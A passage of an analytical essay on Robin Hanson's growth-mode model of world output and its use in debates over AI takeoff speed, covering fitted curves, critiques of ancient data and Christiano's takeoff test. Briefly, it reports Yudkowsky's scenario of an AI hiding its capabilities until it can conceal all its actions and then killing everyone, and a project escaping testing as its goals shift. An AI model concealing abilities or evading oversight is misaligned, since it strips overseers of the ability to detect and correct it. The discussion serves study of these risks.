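|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| CES of three exponentials | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Hyperbola, B = 0.55, infinite in 2047 | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| World economy (IMF) | 3.0% | 3.1% (projected) |

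Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks the infinities show that the model omits something that becomes important at high growth rates, such as natural resources or the time new technology takes to spread. When he ran a simulation in which growth could deplete natural resources, output took off and then collapsed.

But Roodman thinks steady growth is also hard to explain. Standard models produce it only if economists assume that an important factor, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person grew at a fairly constant rate. He therefore thinks the last two centuries may make the world economy look more stable than it is. He thinks a boom and a collapse are both possible, and that AI is the most likely cause of a boom.

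He also criticised the economics behind Hanson's sum of exponentials. Taken literally, the sum implies that an unnoticeably small industrial sector was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. That can't be right, because a term that doubles every 15 years, traced back from 1903, falls below one person's output within about five centuries. A new mode must therefore start at some point, but the sum doesn't include what starts it. Hanson suggested that modes begin once the economy passes a threshold, which would fill this gap, but he did not build this into the fitted curves.

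### How much the ancient data can show

Most population figures for the farming era come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They defended their early estimates by writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that such data cannot show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few separate jumps. When he estimated B from population figures up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. He thought the data were too poor for even that result to mean much. The rise in population after 1500 is also hard to interpret, because much of it may have come from the one-time introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

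Garfinkel leaned towards separate jumps because he thought foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in such different ways. He also cited studies that estimate population roughly from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. They suggest that growth sped up at different times in different regions, as intensive farming began in each, so world totals could blend many local jumps into a smooth curve.

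Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suspected that the starting dates for intensive farming had been chosen to match the rises in population. Garfinkel was unsure about this, and thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data could not help settle the question.

Christiano's main reply compared growth over longer periods. World output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. Starting from four million people, that would mean about 50 billion by the year 1, so growth must have sped up at some point during the farming era. The argument is good, but it depends heavily on the uncertain estimate of output in the year 1. If output only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, to a much more plausible 400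 million people. Christiano acknowledged that a 50% error in the estimate for the year 1 could make that difference.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero eventually leads to infinite output. He also disagreed that data from before the industrial revolution are nearly all that matter, since the theory of growth through ideas is largely about modern economies. He agreed that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and thought it quite possible that all of them are in the past.

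Prehistory is also a problem for Hanson's own fit. In *Testing My Growth Model* he called the early data "pretty poor" and looked to archaeology instead. He predicted that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago. He welcomed finds that fitted this prediction, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

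But the change is much sharper in the 2000 paper, where a power of 2.4 makes farming's weight in the growth rate rise from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. Evidence for a slow transition therefore supports Hanson's later prediction and counts against the 2000 fit.

### Growth that adds instead of multiplying

Data from the last century are far better, and they raise doubts about whether growth within the industrial era is exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a roughly constant amount rather than by the constant percentage economists usually assume. Its percentage growth rate therefore falls as its level rises, which corresponds to B = −1 in the equation for hyperbolic growth.

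American productivity has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. Because the increase stays the same while the total rises, the growth rate fell from 2.5% to about 1% after sixty years. A constant-increment model fitted to data from 1947 to 1983 predicted productivity up to 2019 well, while an exponential model predicted far too much. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the constant-increment model's.

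This makes a fixed industrial doubling time less likely, though it does not refute Hanson directly, because world product also grows through added labour and capital. If productivity keeps rising by constant amounts while population growth slows, world product will take longer and longer to double. That would also delay the next mode, since Hanson estimates its timing by counting doublings.

Jones and colleagues also found one clear jump, from the 1930s to about 1950, when the yearly increase in American productivity rose roughly three and a half times. Neither model could forecast this from earlier data. Steady growth broken by a rare jump looks more like Hanson's growth modes than a hyperbola. But the jump was far smaller than his hundredfold speedups, and it came in the middle of a single transition on his CES curve.

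### Inferring a law from two or three transitions

The choice of curve affects how much warning people would have of much faster growth. On a hyperbola, each doubling of output takes less time than the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so with B at 0.55 the next doubling should take 13 years and the one after that nine. People would have decades to notice, and so far the economy is not on that path. If growth comes in separate modes, it can stay at 3% until shortly before a new mode begins. Steady growth is therefore evidence against a hyperbola but hardly any evidence against a new mode.

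The two pictures differ less over the long run. Roodman pointed out that if each new mode were a hundred times faster than the last, output would still approach infinity in a finite time. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, thinks either picture makes another growth explosion this century plausible, though he finds the case somewhat weaker if history consists of separate modes. Christiano concluded only that growth has some real chance of speeding up during each doubling of output. This claim doesn't depend on a regular pattern in the size of the jumps, but it also doesn't predict a particular doubling time.

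Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks depends on a pattern in past speedups, but the record contains only two changes of mode, with speedups of 246-fold and 144-fold. In the CES fit, the second change is only about half complete, so its speedup is partly a forecast. Hanson assumed that each speedup is a random draw from one unchanging distribution. If the logarithms of the speedups follow a bell curve, the standard 95% range for the next draw, based on two cases, is 0.5-fold to about 68,000-fold. Starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years, the next doubling time could be anywhere from 12 years to 49 minutes.

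Including the roughly 150-fold speedup from animal brains to hunting narrows the forecast's range to between three days and eight weeks. Much of the forecast's apparent precision therefore comes from treating brain size and world product as the same kind of growth. The forecast also depends on which changes count as transitions. In 1947 the writer François Meyer listed four upswings in human history, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE, and only the first and last resemble Hanson's transitions.

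## The model in later arguments over AI takeoff, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 Paul Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the main critic of foom. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes this partly to Hanson's expectation that brain emulations would come first, which looked less likely as machine learning improved. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) revived some of Hanson's arguments for gradual change, but proposed a test instead of forecasting a particular doubling time. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

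A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had so far. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an extremely capable one, and the slightly worse AI should already have a huge effect on the economy. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

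The test measures only how abruptly growth changes, so it can't show whether one company will pull far ahead of the others. That could happen even in a slow takeoff, while a fast takeoff could speed up growth across the whole economy.

### Hanson's forecast under Christiano's test

The test is meaningful only if the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. This is because, unless output was falling beforehand, any year in which it doubles is also the end of a four-year period in which it at least doubled.

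AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies this rule to history, lengthening its two periods in proportion. It finds only two fast cases, both around the arrival of farming. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The industrial revolution counts as slow. These results agree with Hanson's CES fit, which has a sharp transition to farming and a gradual one to industry, but both analyses rely largely on De Long's estimates.

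For the next transition, take the figures in Hanson's May 2000 example: an old doubling time of 6.3 years, a new one of 2.3 weeks and a power of 0.094. Measure t in years from the moment when the two modes are equal. Up to a constant, the CES formula gives

ln C = g₁t + ln(1 + e^(a(g₂ − g₁)t))/a

where g₁ = 0.110 and g₂ = 15.7 are the yearly growth rates of the old and new modes. With a = 0.094 this becomes

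ln C = 0.110t + ln(1 + e^(1.468t))/0.094.

Output doubles when ln C rises by 0.693. The first one-year doubling runs from t = −2.77 to t = −1.77. Over the four years before it, ln C rises by 0.62 (0.44 from the old mode and 0.18 from the new one), so output grows 1.86-fold, just short of doubling. The first four-year doubling ends about 12 weeks after the one-year doubling begins, so Hanson's forecast narrowly counts as a fast takeoff.

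Small changes to the assumptions can change the result a lot. In March 2023 Hanson restated the forecast in the Overcoming Bias post *AI risk again*, with a transition lasting roughly a decade and a new doubling time of a few months or less. In the last two rows of the table, "a decade" is the time the new mode's weight in the growth rate takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

| Old doubling time | New doubling time | Transition | Growth in the four years before | Result |
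|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 2.3 weeks | power 0.094 (as for industry) | 1.86-fold | narrowly fast |
| 6.3 years | 2.3 weeks | power 2.4 (as for farming) | 1.55-fold | fast |
| 23 years (3% growth) | 2.3 weeks | power 0.094 | 1.38-fold | fast |
| 15 years | 3 months | ten years | 3.7-fold | slow |
| 15 years | 2.3 weeks | ten years | 3.2-fold | slow |

The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky depends much more on the length of the transition than on the final speed. Hanson's model can't settle it, because Hanson based his assumption about the length of the next transition on a single past case.

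A simpler example comes from the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year. The economy's first one-year doubling happens as AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before the start of that doubling, AI output was about 1% of human output, so total output almost doubled over those four years, and any growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff is slow if AI output grows by less than about threefold a year and fast if it grows by more. Even in the slow case, AI is barely visible in the economy five years before the end of the first one-year doubling.

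### Catastrophe before growth

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky denied that economic output would give any warning. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, if an AI dismantling the solar system counted as the one-year doubling.

One reason was that regulators and slow adoption hold output back. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that approval took most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Another was that an AI might hide what it can do. An AI that could conceal 95% of its actions would do nothing because it would expect to be caught, but one that could conceal everything might act.

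He also argued that a system with 95% of the technology might not have even 10% of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but have built no spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a small change could produce a large jump in both. He expected AI developers to find such improvements earlier because they are trying to make useful systems. This answers the chimpanzee example well, but it doesn't address regulation or concealment, which could keep useful systems out of the growth figures for years.

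Yudkowsky's position is hard to test with economic data. He predicts ordinary growth until the end, and Hanson's model also predicts ordinary growth until a few years before a new mode takes over.

### From curves to causes

Hanson's curves show how growth changed without modelling why. Later researchers have mostly worked the other way round, asking what an economy would do if AI could replace human labour. A standard formula makes output Y depend on technology A, capital K and labour L:

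Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

With α at about one third, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, so investment alone cannot keep growth going. If machines can do everything workers do, the economy can build its own labour and the formula reduces to Y = AK. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output. With A fixed, output grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how fast machines can make more machines. If the machines also do research and raise A, the growth rate keeps rising.

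The case with fixed A is a growth mode in Hanson's sense, and the case with rising A resembles the hyperbola. Hanson suggested in 2023 that a fully automated factory has a doubling time of a few months. This estimate supports the forecast of very fast growth without relying on the hunting era.

Tom Davidson used this kind of reasoning in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years. He argued that AI systems could restore the feedback between output and ideas that broke when birth rates fell, because more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson considered explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and stagnation plausible too. The economists in a survey he cites disagreed, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth per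 person would average under 5% a year.

Davidson also considered the view that growth rose in separate steps, as in Hanson's model. He thought that it gave less reason to expect explosive growth, but that anyone using it to rule out such growth would have to explain why steps happened before but will not happen again. This is a modest and reasonable use of the historical record. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AI safety similarly cites Hanson's 2000 paper as evidence that explosive growth is possible.

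In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. The result holds even if investment is delayed, and it does not require increasing returns to scale. They thought regulation could prevent such growth, though probably only with lasting coordination between countries.

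The philosopher Toby Ord looked more closely at the feedback loop itself in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most models treat self-improvement as continuous. In practice an AI has to design, train and test its successor, and Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If A is now the AI's ability and f(A) the improvement made in one round, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

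Each round adds a finite amount, so ability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds happen before it. For that, the generation time, or the length of a round, must shrink quickly towards zero. It does in Yudkowsky's 2008 example of researchers who run on their own chips, where each round takes half as long as the last. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

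Growth can be enormous without becoming infinite. If ability A starts at 2 and each six-month round adds f(A) = A², ability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two years. The continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity in three months. Ord's argument removes the infinity and much of the false precision about dates, but it is still quite compatible with foom. He also thinks self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which bears directly on whether a takeoff would be local.

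### How the 2008 predictions have held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written on the forum LessWrong after the release of GPT-4, scores the side predictions the two men made from 2008 to 2013. It slightly favours Hanson overall, though several commenters disagreed with individual scores.

Yudkowsky better predicted which kind of machine would come first. Hanson had thought emulations slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI. AI has since advanced enormously, while human brain emulation is still far off. Hanson also admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a database by hand, which Yudkowsky correctly dismissed.

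Hanson did better on whether AI projects would learn from each other. He had expected designs to converge, and most of the field now uses one design, the transformer. An improvement to it can therefore help systems for language, images and speech. The review also sides with Hanson on whether AIs could share what they have learned. Some commenters objected that companies usually train new language models from scratch. Others replied that developers routinely train one model on another's outputs, which passes on some of the other model's abilities.

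The review counts computing power as a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop could probably run a mind about as smart as a person. One commenter calculated that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became 44 times more efficient, while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold.

Other commenters thought this win was less clear. One argued that language models need a lot of computing power to work at all, but that most of the innovation in them came from better algorithms. This commenter also thought researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's research papers than from today's chips. The review notes, however, that even a frugal AI startup buys machines that would have outperformed every supercomputer of 2008.

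It is harder to say whether progress needed a few insights or many. Yudkowsky had suggested about ten, perhaps only one or two important ones. The review sides with Hanson because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited GPT-4's improvement to a hundred or so small changes. A commenter answered that the transformer was a simple idea and that much of the rest came from scale. Hanson and Yudkowsky can each cite part of this history as support, since neither had said clearly what would count as an insight.

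So far, several companies are also close rivals. One commenter on the review observed that any technology company with expert researchers could usually find the money to build a model close to the best. Another said Hanson had an obvious advantage because he expected large projects that sell their output to the world. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once an AI can do most of the work of improving itself, and companies that are close today could still move far apart at that point.

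### Hanson's own timelines

In 2008, neither man was confident that human-level AI would arrive soon. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he thought it was at least a century away and perhaps several. He compared the AI boom of the time to earlier ones, including one in the 1960s, when people took progress in chess as a sign that machines would soon do everything. He argued that innovation mostly comes in small steps, and that if the field had taken about seventy years to get halfway, it was unlikely to cover the other half in the next five.

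The argument depends on knowing roughly how far the field has come, and Hanson relied on experienced researchers who said they were not close. The estimate of a century now looks much too long. It was also hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper, because most of that paper's dates for the next growth mode fall before 2119.

In the 2023 post, Hanson wrote that the next transition might come within "the next few centuries" and named AI as its most likely cause. He added that another jump to an even faster mode might follow within a year or two. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* traces these forecasts to the table of modes in the 2000 paper.

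Hanson still thought foom very unlikely, because one small project would have to find an extremely powerful innovation, keep everyone else from using it and escape ordinary testing while its goals changed. He wrote that large parts of the world had grown together in past transitions. He also argued that a decade-long transition would give testers plenty of time to notice problems. But the figures in the 2000 paper give a transition of about three years by the measure used in the table above, which would leave testers much less time than he suggested.

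### Fast capabilities and slow output

AI capabilities are improving much faster than the world economy, which is still growing by only a little over 3% a year. AI also already does some of the work of AI research. Ord lists systems that have found better training methods, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new models and run experiments to improve them. Leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI do more of the work of designing and building its successor.

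### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, an economist of long-run growth, describes production as a chain of tasks limited by its weak links, the tasks performed worst. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In his view, growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones expects AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep rising quickly, but he expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

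Hanson's CES formula can show the effect if its power is negative. If the power is −1 and machines become infinitely productive at a share s of equally important tasks, while productivity at the human tasks stays the same, output rises by a factor of only 1/(1 − s). Automating half of all tasks doubles output and automating 90% raises it tenfold, so the largest gains come as the last tasks are automated.

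Hanson fitted positive powers to past transitions, which means the faster mode can eventually take over. The comparison with Jones's links isn't exact, because Hanson's modes are whole ways of running an economy and Jones's links are tasks within one. Still, much of the disagreement is about whether AI can replace the slow human parts of the economy or will be limited by them.

The resulting forecasts differ widely. Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Some AI developers expect growth of 10% a year or more much sooner. They could be right even if weak links matter, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly.

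Growth of 10% a year would be extraordinary, but it would not alone show that a new mode had begun. In Hanson's CES fit, the industrial mode eventually reaches 11.6% a year, so 10% could be that mode approaching its full rate later than expected. A new mode in Hanson's sense would have to push growth well past 11.6% and then hold it at a new steady rate. Hanson suggested in 2019 that researchers track how many American jobs machines take over, which might show a change before total output does. For Jones, the sign would be machines taking over the last tasks that limit everything else, since impressive results on other tasks would do little for growth.

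Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay the benefits. Someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman only at software to do great harm by breaking one link, such as the financial system. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that catastrophe could come while output still looks normal, and it doesn't depend on an AI hiding its abilities or improving itself overnight.
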